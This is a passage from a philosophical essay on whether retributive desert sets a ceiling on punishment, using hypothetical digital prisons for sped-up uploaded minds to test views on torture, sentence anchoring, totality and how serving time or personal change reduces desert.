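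The second step seems to depend on the limits of ordinary punishment. A state can execute a multiple murderer only once and can imprison one only until death, so it can add suffering only by making the punishment more intense. Digital prisons would remove that constraint. Suppose, with invented figures, that each month of the torture is as bad as 20 years in an ordinary prison. The torturer then deserves the equivalent of 200 years in prison, which would take about an hour and three-quarters for a mind running a million times faster than a brain. Only people who insist that the punishment match the crime in kind would still require torture. Prolonged punishment would thus remove one of the better arguments for amplified punishment, though the torturer would still experience 200 years in prison.

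Two decades later, Kershnar argued in *Desert Collapses* (2022) that nobody deserves anything. A community that still believes in desert can't use this claim to reject the earlier argument, and has to say which of its steps is wrong.

### Deserved, but too horrible to do

In *Justice, Civilization, and the Death Penalty*, the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman (1985) rejects the third step. He thinks that torturing torturers would be just, but that states should still refuse to do it.

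Reiman bases *lex talionis* on the equality of persons, using one argument from Hegel and one from Kant. In the Hegelian argument, a criminal claims a right over the victim that the victim does not have over the criminal, and doing the same thing back denies that claim. In the Kantian argument, a rational person who treats others in a certain way authorises them to treat that person the same way. Reiman concludes from each argument that offenders deserve suffering equal to what they imposed.

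He thinks this gives victims, and the state on their behalf, a right to punish but no duty. Victims may forgive their attackers, so having the right must be enough to restore their equality. The argument from Kant cannot establish a duty either, because it would then oblige people to copy everything, good or bad, that anyone did to others.

Because punishing in full is optional, a range of punishments is just. The harshest just punishment equals the crime, and anything harsher wrongs the offender. A punishment is too lenient if nobody could impose it while sincerely believing that the offender deserves equal suffering, as with a small fine for rape. Reiman thinks thirty years in prison for murder is severe enough, because he cannot see how imprisonment from age 20 to age 50 could be anything less than extremely severe.

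This gives positive retributivists an argument for a cap below the ceiling. Even a community that thinks murder deserves far more than 30 years could accept a 30-year cap without treating the victim's death as trivial.

Reiman's example of a just but monstrous penalty is for a multiple murderer. The state could nearly kill the murderer and revive them, once for every victim but the last, and then execute them. A digital prison could go further by deleting the prisoner and restoring them from a backup each time.

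Reiman objects to torture because it combines intense pain with one person's total subjection to another. Prisoners can sometimes take their minds off their situation, but severe physical pain takes over the whole mind. Torturers also have to harden themselves against someone begging them to stop, and Reiman thinks a society should not display that hardness. He regards refusing to do horrible things, even to people who deserve them, as part of civilisation. In support, he cites the sociologist Émile Durkheim's evidence that punishments grow milder as societies become more advanced.

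None of these reasons depends on desert, and Reiman doesn't claim that they do. He accepts that a state might have to impose a horrible punishment if nothing else would prevent something worse.

Reiman's reasons apply clearly to amplified punishment but less clearly to 1,000 years in an ordinary digital prison, which would involve the kind of distress that he thinks prisoners can sometimes set aside. But the prisoner's subjection would be more complete than in any execution chamber, since the jailer would control everything the prisoner perceived. Nobody would have to listen to the prisoner beg, because an official could start the program and leave. That would probably not reassure Reiman, who thinks lethal injection may have reduced physical pain only by making the prisoner's subjection more obvious.

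A positive retributivist can object to Reiman's premise that withholding deserved punishment is a loss only if the sentence falls below the bottom of the range. Moore would say that any shortfall loses some justice. He could still agree that the horror of torture outweighs that loss, but a community that finds nothing horrible in torturing torturers would not. Telling such a community that it is uncivilised is unlikely to help. McMahan, in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, opposes torture but warns against treating it as a simple matter of civilisation versus barbarism. He is equally doubtful about unexplained appeals to human dignity.

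### Respect for the offender

In one of the best-known appeals of this kind, Kant held that some punishments dishonour humanity itself, such as quartering people, having dogs tear them apart, and cutting off their noses and ears. Like Alyosha, he would have had Dostoevsky's general shot, not thrown to the hounds. Kant also thought that a state could not punish rape with rape, because that would itself be a crime against humanity. Although he believed that punishment should equal the crime, he accepted that some equal punishments are wrong.

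One way to tell whether a limit on punishment comes from desert is to check whether it changes with the seriousness of the crime. The most a thief deserves is less than the most a murderer deserves, but Kant's bar on degrading punishments protects the worst murderer as fully as the thief, because it depends on the offender's humanity and not on what the offender did.

The bar is also less protective than it sounds, since Kant recommended castrating rapists. It is unclear how the bar applies to a digital mind, because Kant's examples, such as cutting off ears, involve injuring a body. If these punishments are degrading because they reduce a person to a helpless thing, amplified punishment would be degrading too, but pain inside a computer might not count if what matters is public mutilation. This uncertainty gives some force to McMahan's complaint that dignity is left unexplained.

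The philosopher Jean Hampton tied retribution much more closely to respect. In her view, a crime conveys the false message that the wrongdoer is worth more than the victim. Punishment defeats that claim and reasserts that the two are equal. But a punishment that treats the wrongdoer as worthless also conveys a false message, because it denies that equality.

Hampton's bar on cruelty comes from her reason for punishing offenders at all. It is not a limit on how much they deserve, because it too is the same however serious the crime is. A community that punishes for her reason would contradict itself by torturing, but one that follows Reiman could change its mind about what is too horrible and keep its theory of punishment.

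But Reiman also starts from equal worth, and he concludes that torturing torturers would be just. He and Hampton differ over what torturing a guilty person expresses. Reiman points out that locking up a kidnapper is physically much like kidnapping but is not the same wrong, because the kidnapper is not innocent. A defender of torture could similarly say that torturing the guilty treats them as worth no more than their victims, not as worthless.

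To answer this, Hampton needs to show that torture degrades anyone who undergoes it. Reiman's own account of punishment helps her. He thinks punishment should make offenders recognise that they and their victims are equals, so he requires offenders to be sane during it. Someone in such pain that they can only want it to stop cannot recognise this. They might recognise it afterwards, but they would do so by reflecting on the pain, and ten months of agony seem unnecessary for that.

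Hampton's argument would rule out 1,000 years in prison if the sentence destroyed the prisoner's mind, much as Lippke's bar on degradation would. But a sentence that long does not obviously deny anyone's worth if conditions are decent and the prisoner stays sane.

### A message the offender can answer

Antony Duff sees punishment as communication. The community tells offenders that it condemns what they did, and hopes that they will accept this, repent and make amends through the burden of the sentence. Because it addresses them as people who can understand reasons, they must be able to respond and remain free to reject the message.

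Torture fails as communication because a person in agony cannot consider whether the community is right. Frightening or hurting people until they say they are sorry does not produce repentance. A digital prison also could not satisfy Duff by editing a prisoner's mind to create remorse, even if the edit were painless and took a second.

Duff's view connects the bar on cruelty to desert more closely than Reiman's or Kant's. If offenders deserve censure, then pain that prevents them from understanding it is not part of what they deserve, however much censure they deserve. The bar then follows from the kind of treatment offenders deserve, not the amount. This argument fails against a community that believes wrongdoers deserve suffering itself, because on that view torment is the kind of treatment they deserve.

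The argument also has a gap, because a court could impose an hour of torture and follow it with ten calm years in which the prisoner could think and reply. Duff could answer that the torture works on people whether or not they see any reason in it, so it puts pressure on them without communicating anything. This seems right, but prison puts pressure on people too. Duff defends the hardship of prison as a kind of penance, which offenders can take up to express their own remorse. It is difficult to imagine anyone using torture that way, although a community with severe religious penances might claim that its members do.

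### The gap between prison and torture

Retributivists who forbid torture may still think that ordinary prison is too mild for some crimes. Roache proposed her four technologies to punish such crimes more severely. In a comment under her post, David Wallace replied that whips, racks, branding irons and starvation diets are already available. British law does not use them, he argued, because people think it wrong for the state to inflict such suffering on anyone, even those who have inflicted comparable suffering. They have therefore already given up the idea that punishment must match the victim's suffering, so they do not need the new technology. Anyone who still holds that idea can use the old cruelties instead.

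Roache answered that she assumes the most severe current sentences could become more unpleasant without immediately turning into torture, and called this margin the "humanity gap". She would not support a method that turned out to be inhumane.

Refusing to use the rack means giving up full parity of suffering, as Wallace says, but it doesn't show that current sentences are severe enough. Roache can therefore consistently reject the rack and look for something harsher than 30 years in prison. But the upper limit on how harsh that punishment can be doesn't come from desert, because the line between severe treatment and torture is the same for a thief as for Daniel Pelka's killers, even though they deserve very different sentences.

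The gap may also be narrow. Another commenter, Owen Schaefer, noticed a difficulty for punishments that extend a prisoner's life. The prisoner seems to benefit if the extra years are worth living, but if the prison makes them so bad that they are not, it seems to be practising psychological torture. Roache replied that she would not condone making prisoners' lives not worth living, but that life in prison should not be much better for them than death. Her position leaves little room, though there is more if the prisoner would otherwise have spent those years free, since prison can be much worse than freedom and still better than death.

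Luke Davies (2014), in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, argued that three of the four technologies would fall outside the gap. He left aside robot officers, because Roache had not said exactly what they would change. His objections to the others were:

- A sentence of more than ten human lifetimes would make the prisoner's life no longer worth living.
- A drug that sped up thought without speeding up the prisoner's surroundings would shut prisoners in with their own thoughts, which he considered psychological torture.
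- A thousand years of simulated hard labour would cause severe psychological damage, even though it did no physical harm.

The objection to the drug does not apply to an uploaded prisoner whose simulated surroundings run at the same speed as their mind. The other two objections depend on how people would react, and Davies said he would change his view if the evidence went against him. Anders Sandberg, who was working on a paper with Roache, suspected that the evidence might go against Davies, because people adapt to bad conditions better than others expect.

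Davies admitted that he had no principle for distinguishing severe punishment from torture. Sandberg asked whether calling something "grossly inhumane" could mean more than that it offends current cultural standards. He suggested that a surgeon might remove a bullet from a suspect's body under local anaesthetic without offending human dignity, while decades in prison change both body and personality. Davies replied, and Sandberg agreed, that a general principle against inhumane treatment could apply differently in different societies. For example, keeping people alive for many normal lifetimes just to imprison them would be inhumane now, but a sentence of that length could be permissible once everyone lived that long.

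With this concession, Davies's principle might allow communities of digital minds to impose sentences of several centuries if their members normally live for thousands of years. The concession would not make amplified punishment any more acceptable, because agony is no milder for someone who expects a long life.

### Limits that come from outside retribution

Several critics think retributivists are wrong to credit their theory with restraint. Geeraets (2021), in *The Enduring Pertinence of the Basic Principle of Retribution*, describes retribution as the simple principle that an evil calls for a response of equal force. Children grasp it quickly, and it can underlie revenge as well as punishment. Its only restriction is that the response should not exceed the wrong. In his view, the other restrictions that make punishment humane exist to limit retribution. For example, people soften "an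 eye for an eye" because they think the law should be a symbol against cruelty.

Ristroph's *Proportionality as a Principle of Limited Government* (2005) makes a similar argument about the state. She notes that writers on punishment often give one reason for a minimum sentence and another for a maximum. Cesare Beccaria, the eighteenth-century reformer, wanted punishment to be severe enough to deter, but he opposed cruelty out of concern for human dignity and freedom. Kant wanted offenders to get all the punishment they deserved, but on Ristroph's reading he opposed anything more because it would fail to treat them as ends in themselves. The legal scholar Eric Muller defends retributivism, but he bases his argument against excessive sentences on the equal worth of offenders. Ristroph observes that people can believe in equal worth without being retributivists. People can also accept Hampton's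 premise without being retributivists.

Ristroph concludes that the ceiling on punishment is a limit on government power. A liberal state has to respect liberty and equality as well as punish crime, so no theory of punishment can give it absolute power over someone who breaks the law. Even prisoners awaiting execution keep the right not to be tortured. This limit on the state's power explains why the ban on torture is the same whether the state punishes for retribution, deterrence or any other reason.

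In *How (Not) to Think Like a Punisher* (2009), Ristroph cites California to support her complaint that desert rarely restrains anyone. The state is one of the few jurisdictions to make retribution a controlling principle of sentencing, yet it has a notoriously severe "three strikes" law for repeat offenders. Under that law, one man received two consecutive terms of 25 years to life for stealing nine videotapes.

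The critics' case is stronger for cruelty than for excess. Geeraets accepts that retribution forbids a response greater than the wrong, and Ristroph accepts that some retributivist theories have a limit built into their purpose. For example, the philosopher Herbert Morris argues that criminals gain an unfair advantage by dropping the self-restraint that everyone else maintains, and that punishment takes this advantage away. Once the advantage is gone, so is that reason for punishing them. But the theory does not forbid painful ways of removing it.

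*The Dogma of Opposing Welfare and Retribution* (Dahan Katz, 2023) shows why this need not be a problem for retributivists. Retributivism explains why it can be right to punish people, but it isn't a complete account of morality. A deserved punishment can still be exploitative, oppressive or discriminatory, and retributivists need other principles to explain what is wrong with it. They can also use such principles to forbid torture, without giving up any of their beliefs about desert. Dahan Katz also suggests that concern for people's equal worth can support both retribution and the promotion of human welfare. If so, the bar on cruelty could lie outside retributivism and still rest on the same concern that supports retribution.

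### Desert and the rest of a community's morality

Neighbours can use a community's own principles to defend a cap on punishment if the community accepts a bar on cruelty, even one that doesn't come from desert. If its members think that a torturer deserves ten months of agony but that no human being may impose them, the neighbours can ask the community to keep to that belief, whether it is about dignity, civilisation or the proper powers of a court.

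A limit that came from desert would bind every community that accepted the ban on excess, even one that had never thought about dignity. If the limit came from a community's wider morality instead, it would bind only communities that shared that morality, and neighbours would have to find out what each one believes. A community that agreed with Kershnar could accept a cap at the ceiling and still torture torturers. Ristroph's argument would not persuade it unless it also believed in limited government. Otherwise, her argument would rest on the kind of foreign morality that retributivist communities object to.

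Wallace's argument suggests a test of whether the bar on cruelty comes from desert. A community that has always been able to rack its torturers but never has probably accepts some limit below parity. However, it may have refrained only because torture upsets prison staff, attracts sadists or cannot be undone if the prisoner turns out to be innocent. Digital prisons would remove the first two worries, and deleting a prisoner's memories might seem to reduce the third. A better test is whether the community would still refuse if the punishment were cheap and private and guilt were certain, as Reiman, Hampton and Duff all would.

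A bar on cruelty need not limit the length of a prison sentence. For the torturer, it rules out ten months of agony but could leave the 200-year sentence in place. To reject that sentence too, a community would have to think that 200 years in prison is cruel, or that the torturer deserves less than the victim suffered.

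## How the ceiling is set and what can raise it

A community that refuses to torture anyone still has to decide how many years in a decent prison a murderer deserves. Ranking crimes by seriousness is easier than deciding how much to punish each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research in which people from many backgrounds consistently ranked even very similar thefts, such as sneaking into an open garage and breaking into a locked house. But a ranking doesn't settle how severe the punishments should be, since a code that punished every crime with a fine, from $1 for the least serious to $100 for murder, could put them all in the right order.

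Penal theorists call this the anchoring problem. Until particular crimes are tied to definite penalties, all penalties can rise or fall together, or the gaps between them can widen, without changing how the crimes rank. Petrov (2023) offers a psychological explanation, which is that people naturally connect harm with blame but have no precise way to convert harm into prison terms. This leaves judges open to anchoring effects, in which they shift a sentence towards a number someone happens to mention. Once prosecutors start asking for 1,000 years, a 200-year sentence may begin to look lenient.

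### The harshest penalty for the worst crime

In 1973 the philosopher John Kleinig proposed fixing the scale of punishments at two points, because he thought one point would leave it partly arbitrary. The most trivial wrong gets the lightest penalty the state can effectively inflict, which in his example is a day in prison for offensive language. The worst crime gets the harshest penalty, and other crimes fall in between according to their seriousness. Matching the worst crime to the harshest penalty is familiar from debates about the death penalty, where the retributive case, as Mandery states it, is that murderers have committed the most serious offence imaginable and so deserve the most severe treatment.

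Suppose a penal code sets a sentence of one day for the most trivial crime and 40 years for murder. The community then buys a computer that can run a sentence of 1,000 subjective years and raises the penalty for murder to that length. The new sentences for the crimes in between depend on how severity rises with seriousness, which Husak lists among the open questions about proportionality. Severity might rise in a straight line, or each step up in seriousness might multiply the sentence by a fixed factor.

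| Old sentence | New sentence, straight line | New sentence, fixed factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| 2 years | 50 years | 18 years |
| 10 years | 250 years | 157 years |
| 40 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |

Either way, a burglar who would have served two years now serves at least 18. The community could avoid this by stretching only the top of the scale, with two years for the burglary and 1,000 for the murder. The crimes would stay in the same order, but on the straight-line view the sentences would now imply that the murder is 500 times as serious as the burglary, up from 20 times, even though neither crime has changed.

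Kleinig's method also needs a harshest penalty, and a digital prison may not have one, since a computer that can run for 1,000 years can presumably run for 1,001. If the community made unending punishment the harshest penalty, a crime one-twentieth as serious as murder would earn one-twentieth of an unending sentence, which is also unending.

The method works better if "harshest" means the harshest penalty that is morally acceptable. In the encyclopedia's version, each jurisdiction chooses its anchor points from broad bands of acceptable severity. A new machine would not move those points. But someone still has to say which penalties are acceptable for murder, which was the original question.

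### Convention and restraint

The penologist Andrew von Hirsch, in *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, accepts that the ceiling on punishment is partly a matter of convention. He sees punishment as a way of blaming people. A fine expresses disapproval, unlike a tax of the same amount. Since a heavier penalty expresses more blame, two robbers who committed similar crimes should get similar sentences. But how much blame a year in prison expresses depends partly on the sentences for other crimes, so a state that raised or lowered every sentence in proportion might be changing only the convention.

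This seems to allow a community to multiply its sentences by 25, but von Hirsch has a separate argument for keeping penalties moderate. He thinks the law should appeal first to people's sense of right and wrong. The unpleasantness of punishment gives people who understand that appeal but are still tempted another reason to obey. As penalties rise, the threat matters more and the moral appeal less, so someone who faces 50 years for a burglary hardly needs to consider whether burglary is wrong. Eventually the law treats people like a dog threatened with a stick, in Hegel's comparison.

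The idea that convention determines how much blame a sentence expresses supports the same conclusion. If 1,000 years on the new scale expresses the same blame as 40 years on the old one, the court would lock the murderer up for 25 times as long without condemning them any more strongly. That should trouble anyone who punishes to express blame, though it would not trouble a community that thinks the suffering is good in itself.

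Convention protects offenders much less once sentencing practice has changed. Brooks (2025), in *A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory*, points out that people who agree on a life sentence for murder may only be reporting what the legal system has taught them to expect. Some early surveys that von Hirsch relied on were of judges, police officers and college students, many of whom would have known the existing penalties. Brooks adds that people can agree on a sentence for different reasons, since one may think it deserved and another may think it a good deterrent. If, for a generation, a community sentenced murderers to 1,000 years, a survey might well find that its members thought that sentence was right.

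### Grounds for refusing the stretch

Direct equivalence, the third way to fix the scale, does not depend on what prisons can do. It compares the offender's loss with the victim's, and a faster computer does not change what the victim lost. So a community that accepted Lewis's 40 years for murder on this basis would have no reason to raise the figure when the computer arrived. But according to the encyclopedia, equivalence probably cannot produce a plausible scale for every crime. Taking $10 from someone who stole $10 is too lenient, and more abstract versions of the rule tend to be too vague to help.

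Retributivists who reject equivalence can still reject the longer sentence, because they believe that desert depends on what the offender did, and a murder does not become worse because the community later buys a computer. The community's best reply is that murderers always deserved 1,000 years but died before they could serve them, and that the computer makes the full sentence possible.

Sentences for lesser crimes are a good test of that reply. A community that had always given burglars two years could have given them 50 in an ordinary prison, so death cannot explain why it didn't. If two years is right for burglary and murder is 20 times as serious, murder deserves 40 years. To justify 1,000 years, the community would have to believe that murder is 500 times as serious. It may believe that, which would make its position consistent, but it would help to know whether anyone there believed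 it before the computer arrived.

A further objection is that raising the ceiling would treat similar offenders unequally. Suppose two people commit equally serious murders a year apart. One gets 40 years because the court passes sentence before the computer arrives, and the other gets 1,000. If the community also stretched the rest of the scale, a newly convicted burglar could serve 50 years while a murderer sentenced earlier serves 40.

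The community could restore equality by resentencing its earlier murderers to 1,000 years. But that would impose a heavier penalty than the law allowed when they committed the crime, which European human rights law forbids. Resentencing also couldn't reach murderers who had already died.

Equal treatment doesn't prove that the old scale was right. Every change in sentencing creates some inequality between earlier and later offenders. If two jurisdictions may anchor their scales differently, perhaps one jurisdiction may do so at different times. But a reduction is much easier to make fair than an increase. A community that cut its sentence for murder from 1,000 years to 40 could also shorten the sentences of people already in prison, and nobody would be punished more severely than the law had allowed.

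Uncertainty about the right amount of punishment is also a reason for refusing longer sentences. Bronsther argues in *Vague Comparisons and Proportional Sentencing* (2019) that comparisons between crimes and punishments are so vague that a very wide range of sentences counts as "not undeserved". He concludes that retributivism can justify only the least harmful sentence in that range. If the range for a murder ran from 20 to 60 years, the court should impose 20. With a digital prison available, people might extend the top of the range to 1,000 years, but the sentence would still be 20.

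The encyclopedia reaches a similar result through parsimony, the principle that punishment should be no more than is sufficient. It distinguishes this from mercy, which gives offenders less than they deserve. Parsimony is a reason to choose a lower scale of punishments, and that scale then determines what offenders in the jurisdiction deserve. Positive retributivists may not be persuaded, since they deny that deserved suffering should be minimised. But they also think it wrong to punish offenders more than they deserve, and a court that is unsure how much an offender deserves is less likely to make that mistake if it sentences near the bottom of the range.

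### The sceptics

Lacey and Pickard (2015), in *The Chimera of Proportionality*, argue that appealing to proportionality in the abstract does not limit punishment. They say the idea that a penalty should match a crime is useful only where people already agree on which penalties match which crimes, or where institutions enforce an answer.

Lacey and Pickard draw their evidence from what happened after desert regained support in the 1970s. Its supporters expected it to restrain the state, but in the United States and in England and Wales, sentences grew longer and prison conditions grew worse. Punishment increased much less in Sweden and the other Nordic countries, which adopted similar ideas. Lacey and Pickard attribute much of the difference to political and economic institutions. People tend to respond to wrongdoing by seeking reconciliation when they expect to benefit from continued cooperation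 with one another.

von Hirsch interprets the same period differently. Guidelines in Minnesota and Oregon that relied explicitly on desert set sentences well below American norms, and he blames much of the harshness on measures such as mandatory sentences, which disregard proportion. The two accounts are partly compatible. Desert can help officials who already want restraint to achieve it consistently, and it may do little to restrain anyone else.

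Lacey and Pickard's account of older societies may be more relevant to retributivist communities. They argue that people in early modern Europe had a fairly stable sense of which punishments fitted which crimes. This sense depended on a rigid social hierarchy, a belief that authority was sacred, and shared symbols that connected penalties with offences. Thomas Jefferson's bill of 1778 kept some of this symbolism. Under it, anyone who maimed another person would lose the same body part or, if they lacked it, one that a jury judged at least as valuable.

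Lacey and Pickard do not want to bring that world back, but a close-knit religious community might still resemble it. Its members might agree on penalties far more than the citizens of a liberal state do. If so, they could appeal to a definite ceiling, though probably only for familiar penalties such as lashes or years of banishment. No such tradition has a settled view of a 1,000-year sentence served in under nine hours, and religious authorities could take the lack of precedent as a reason to refuse or as permission to experiment.

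Even if everyone agreed on the ceiling, courts would still face Ryberg's problem of deciding when an emergency justifies exceeding it, for example when holding a murderer for one extra day would prevent a terrorist attack.

A single fixed threshold doesn't work. If it is high enough to protect an innocent person from 20 years in prison, it is far too high for one extra day on a murderer's sentence. A sliding threshold, which rises with the size of the excess, is more plausible but much harder to specify. Ryberg doubts that anyone has an intuition that preventing 43 burglaries would justify over-punishing a burglar while preventing 42 would not. Courts would also have to compare burglaries with rapes and murders, and two judges with different intuitions might treat identical offenders differently.

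Retributivists could instead keep an absolute limit and accept some counterintuitive results, arguing that every moral theory has them. Ryberg replies that this would weaken one of their favourite objections to utilitarianism, in which a sheriff can prevent deadly riots only by framing an innocent man. Retributivists say that any theory on which he should do so must be wrong. But if counterintuitive results don't refute a theory, utilitarians can accept this one too.

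The dilemma is serious for a theory of sentencing but matters less for a cap. A community that put the ceiling for murder at 40 years could set an absolute cap at 60, which would let judges exceed the ceiling a little in a real emergency. Hardly any emergency would require a sentence of 1,000 subjective years, since the extra centuries would keep a dangerous person away from the public for only a few more hours of objective time. Lawmakers need not plan for contrived exceptions, such as a terrorist who demands exactly that sentence for a rival.

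### What counts towards the total

Ryberg (2021), in *Retributivism and the (Lack of) Justification of Proportionality*, also questions whether retributivism leads to proportionate punishment. It does so only if punishment is the sole way to give offenders what they deserve and always succeeds in doing so. If what they deserve is suffering, an offender who falls painfully ill after the crime may already have suffered enough without being punished. Another may spend a year in prison without suffering much, which would give the court a reason to continue the punishment.

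This could matter a great deal for digital minds, which might differ far more than people do. A mind with a very even temper might spend 40 years in a cell without much distress. A community that believed in deserved suffering could say that this mind had not yet suffered enough and keep extending its sentence, but release a more sensitive mind early. For such a community, a cap in years would be only a rough substitute for a limit on suffering.

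Von Hirsch measures a penalty's severity by how it typically affects a person's quality of life, not by each offender's sensitivities. This standard is sensible for human beings, who are fairly similar, but courts would have trouble deciding what is typical of digital minds built to many different designs.

Courts commonly deduct time in custody before trial from the sentence, so someone who has waited six months in jail serves only six more months of a one-year term. But custody before trial is not meant as punishment, so a theory that limits only punishment has trouble explaining the deduction. Kolber (2013) argues that believers in proportionality would do best to replace proportional punishment with a broader idea, proportional harsh treatment. A digital suspect who waited one hour for trial on a computer running a million times faster than a brain would already have spent about 114 subjective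 years in custody. If courts deducted all of that time, even a 40-year sentence would be fully served before the trial began.

### When everyone lives longer

A sentence can also become harsher without any change in the law. In a comment under *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, Anders Sandberg noted that life extension might spread through a society for reasons unrelated to prisons. Prisoners who would have died partway through a very long sentence would then serve all of it, and retributivists would have to revise existing sentences to keep them proportionate. He compared this with a parole condition banning internet use, which might have been reasonable in the 1980s or 1990s but now restricts a person's life too severely.

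A life sentence given to a 30-year-old lasts 50 years if they live to 80, but 770 years if they live to 800. The legislators who chose life imprisonment for murder may have thought the crime deserved about 50 years, and they never considered whether it deserved 770. A retributivist who accepts the ban on excessive punishment should want the legislature to reconsider the penalty before anyone serves the longer term.

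A fixed term of 30 years is more than a third of an 80-year life but less than 4% of an 800-year life. That is some reason to think the sentence too light for someone who lives 800 years, since a prisoner released with centuries left can still have a career and a family. But each year in prison is still just as long, so it would be a mistake to multiply the sentence by ten just to keep the fraction the same.

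The better argument for longer sentences is that killing someone does more harm if the victim would have lived longer. Killing a 30-year-old who would have lived to 80 takes away 50 years, while killing one who would have lived to 800 takes away 770, about 15 times as many. If the harm grew in the same proportion, a ceiling of 40 years would rise to 616. The ceiling would reach 1,000 years if people normally lived to 1,280.

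A community with very long lives would therefore have a much better case for raising its ceiling than one that had only bought a computer, because the crime itself would have become worse. But the eighth century of a life might be worth less than the first, and most people would not call it 15 times as bad to murder someone with 15 times as long to live. Digital victims might also have backups. If their friends could restore them with only a day's memories missing, the killing might deserve far less than 40 years. None of this would raise the ceiling for killers like Daniel Pelka's, because their victim lost an ordinary human lifetime.

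### Crimes with many victims

The most direct way to reach a 1,000-year sentence is to add up the punishments for many crimes. If each murder deserves 40 years and desert adds up across crimes, someone who murders 25 people deserves 1,000 years, and someone who murders 100 deserves 4,000. A retributivist could then reject a 1,000-year sentence for one murder but accept it for 25.

Courts in England, Australia and elsewhere limit this kind of addition through the totality principle. A judge sentencing someone for several offences must consider whether the combined sentence is just for the offending as a whole. The result is usually shorter than the sum of the separate sentences, because the offender serves some of them at the same time or the judge shortens them.

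The main retributive defence of the principle is that simply adding sentences together can rank offenders in the wrong order. Twenty-five burglaries at two years each add up to 50 years, more than a murderer would get on a scale that ends at 40. Few people think a persistent burglar is more blameworthy than a murderer, so the judge reduces the total to the range suitable for burglars. The principle would have helped Atdom Patsalis, the Arizona burglar sentenced to 292 years.

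Another defence is that someone who commits 25 burglaries over a few months may have made one bad decision about how to live, and 25 full sentences would punish that one fault 25 times. Judges also try to avoid a "crushing" total that leaves the offender nothing to hope for after release. That reason seems closer to mercy than to desert, and it would be weaker for a digital prisoner who could serve centuries and still have most of a life left.

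These arguments work well for burglary, because the total sentence for several burglaries should not reach the penalties for worse crimes, but much less well for murder, which is already at or near the top of the scale. Ordinal proportionality even supports a heavier sentence for someone who has murdered 100 people than for someone who has murdered one, because murdering 100 people is worse.

A discount would slow the addition without stopping it. If the first murder counted for 40 years and each later one for only four, a hundred murders would still deserve 436 years, and the total would reach 1,000 at the 241st victim. Only a discount that kept growing with each victim, as in Metz and Metz's asymptotic view, could keep the total below a fixed limit for any number of victims.

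Such a discount is hard to defend to a community that believes every victim has equal worth. The argument from fault has some force when one person plants one bomb, because the bomber made a single decision, but the bomber still wronged each victim separately. The hundredth victim's family could reasonably ask why that death added only a week to the sentence. Totality therefore probably stops lesser crimes from adding up to extreme sentences, but it does not stop murders from doing so.

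Digital victims would make it hard even to count the murders. If someone deletes 1,000 identical copies of one mind, a court might find 1,000 murders or only one. If each murder carries 40 years and the sentences are added together, the total would be either 40,000 years or 40.

Neighbours who rely on proportion should therefore propose a limit for each crime rather than one cap for all offenders. A limit of 40 years per murder rules out a 1,000-year sentence in the standard case of one victim. A flat cap of 40 years would also protect someone who had murdered 25 people, and a community that thinks desert increases with each crime would rightly say that its own principles don't require this. The flat cap would need another defence, such as Reiman's view that a state may punish offenders less than they deserve as long as it still takes the crime seriously.

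Even if each crime has its own limit, someone has to choose the figure. Hegel says in *Philosophy of Right* that reason cannot determine whether an offence deserves 40 lashes or 39, or a year in prison or 364 days. He leaves such details to the people who make and apply the law, but insists that a single lash too many is an injustice.

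## Very long sentences, changed offenders and wrongful convictions

Once a community has chosen a sentence length for murder, its courts have to apply it to particular prisoners. These prisoners deserve less further punishment as they serve their time, they change along the way, and some may turn out to be innocent. These facts matter more as sentences get longer, and they give retributivists reasons for restraint that do not depend on believing all suffering is bad.

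### Serving a sentence reduces what is owed

*The End of Liberty* (Kolber 2021) notes that the punishment a person deserves seems to shrink gradually as they undergo it. A murderer who deserves 30 years in prison and has served 10 deserves another 20. After 30 years, one more year would be undeserved. Kolber finds that retributivists agree nearly unanimously that nobody may knowingly punish a person beyond that point.

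This is easy to forget because guilt does not shrink as a sentence is served. In *Still Guilty*, the philosopher Randolph Clarke compares blameworthiness to the verdict in a trial rather than to the sentence. Someone who has served a full term is as guilty as ever but may deserve no further punishment. Clarke thinks that people remain blameworthy for ever, yet he calls it plainly false that they deserve punishment for ever. People still blame Pol Pot, for example, though he is dead and nobody can punish him. So if a murderer is still in prison in the 31st year of a 30-year sentence, the fact that he killed a child gives a guard good reason to condemn him but no reason to keep him locked up.

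Fast digital prisons would make the guard's mistake more tempting. Clarke discusses an example from Jules Coleman and Alexander Sarch, in which a man screams at a ten-year-old girl because her ball rolled into his flowerbed. She is right to resent him that day, but it would be unreasonable for her to resent him as much at 40. During an ordinary 30-year sentence, a bereaved family's anger may fade while the murderer serves it. A sped-up prisoner would finish the same sentence in 16 minutes, before anyone's anger had faded. The family might then feel that the punishment had hardly begun, even though the prisoner had lived through 30 years in a cell.

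Philosophers disagree about what else reduces the debt. Carlsson, in *Deserved Guilt and Blameworthiness over Time*, imagines two people who commit equally bad wrongs, only one of whom feels guilty afterwards. Carlsson thinks the one who feels guilty becomes less blameworthy, because they have already felt guilt that they deserved to feel. If remorse also counted towards a prison sentence, a remorseful murderer would be released early. Clarke replies that feeling guilty is not a punishment, since people can feel guilty without anyone punishing them.

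In *Punishment and Moral Risk*, Kolber (2018) considers a much broader account, in which desert depends on everything a person has done and suffered since birth. On this account, someone with enough unrewarded good deeds could commit a crime and deserve no punishment, which is hard to accept.

These disputes affect how quickly the debt shrinks, but on every version a finite debt eventually ends, even one of 1,000 years.

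### Prisoners who change

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that desert can also shrink because the offender changes. He thought that psychological connections, such as lasting memories, intentions and character traits, matter more than being the same person. The weaker a convict's connections to the person who committed the crime, the less punishment he deserves, in Parfit's view, and if they are very weak, he may deserve none. Parfit's example is a 90-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was 20.

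Khoury and Matheson make a similar argument about blame in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?* (2018). They accept that it will always be true that a murderer was blameworthy at the time of the murder, but they deny that the murderer must stay equally blameworthy for as long as they are the same person. They point out that being the same person requires very little. On the leading psychological theory, an adult is the same person as a certain two-year-old because the mind at each age overlaps with the mind at the next. But the adult may have none of the toddler's memories or distinctive traits.

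Their main example is Leon, a ruthless conquistador who drinks from a well that lets people live past 500. At 30 he massacres the native inhabitants of an island. His character changes slowly, and by the age of 530 he is a moral saint who remembers nothing of the massacre and has none of the beliefs or desires that led to it. Khoury and Matheson think he is no longer to blame, because blaming someone involves attributing a flaw to them and Leon no longer has one.

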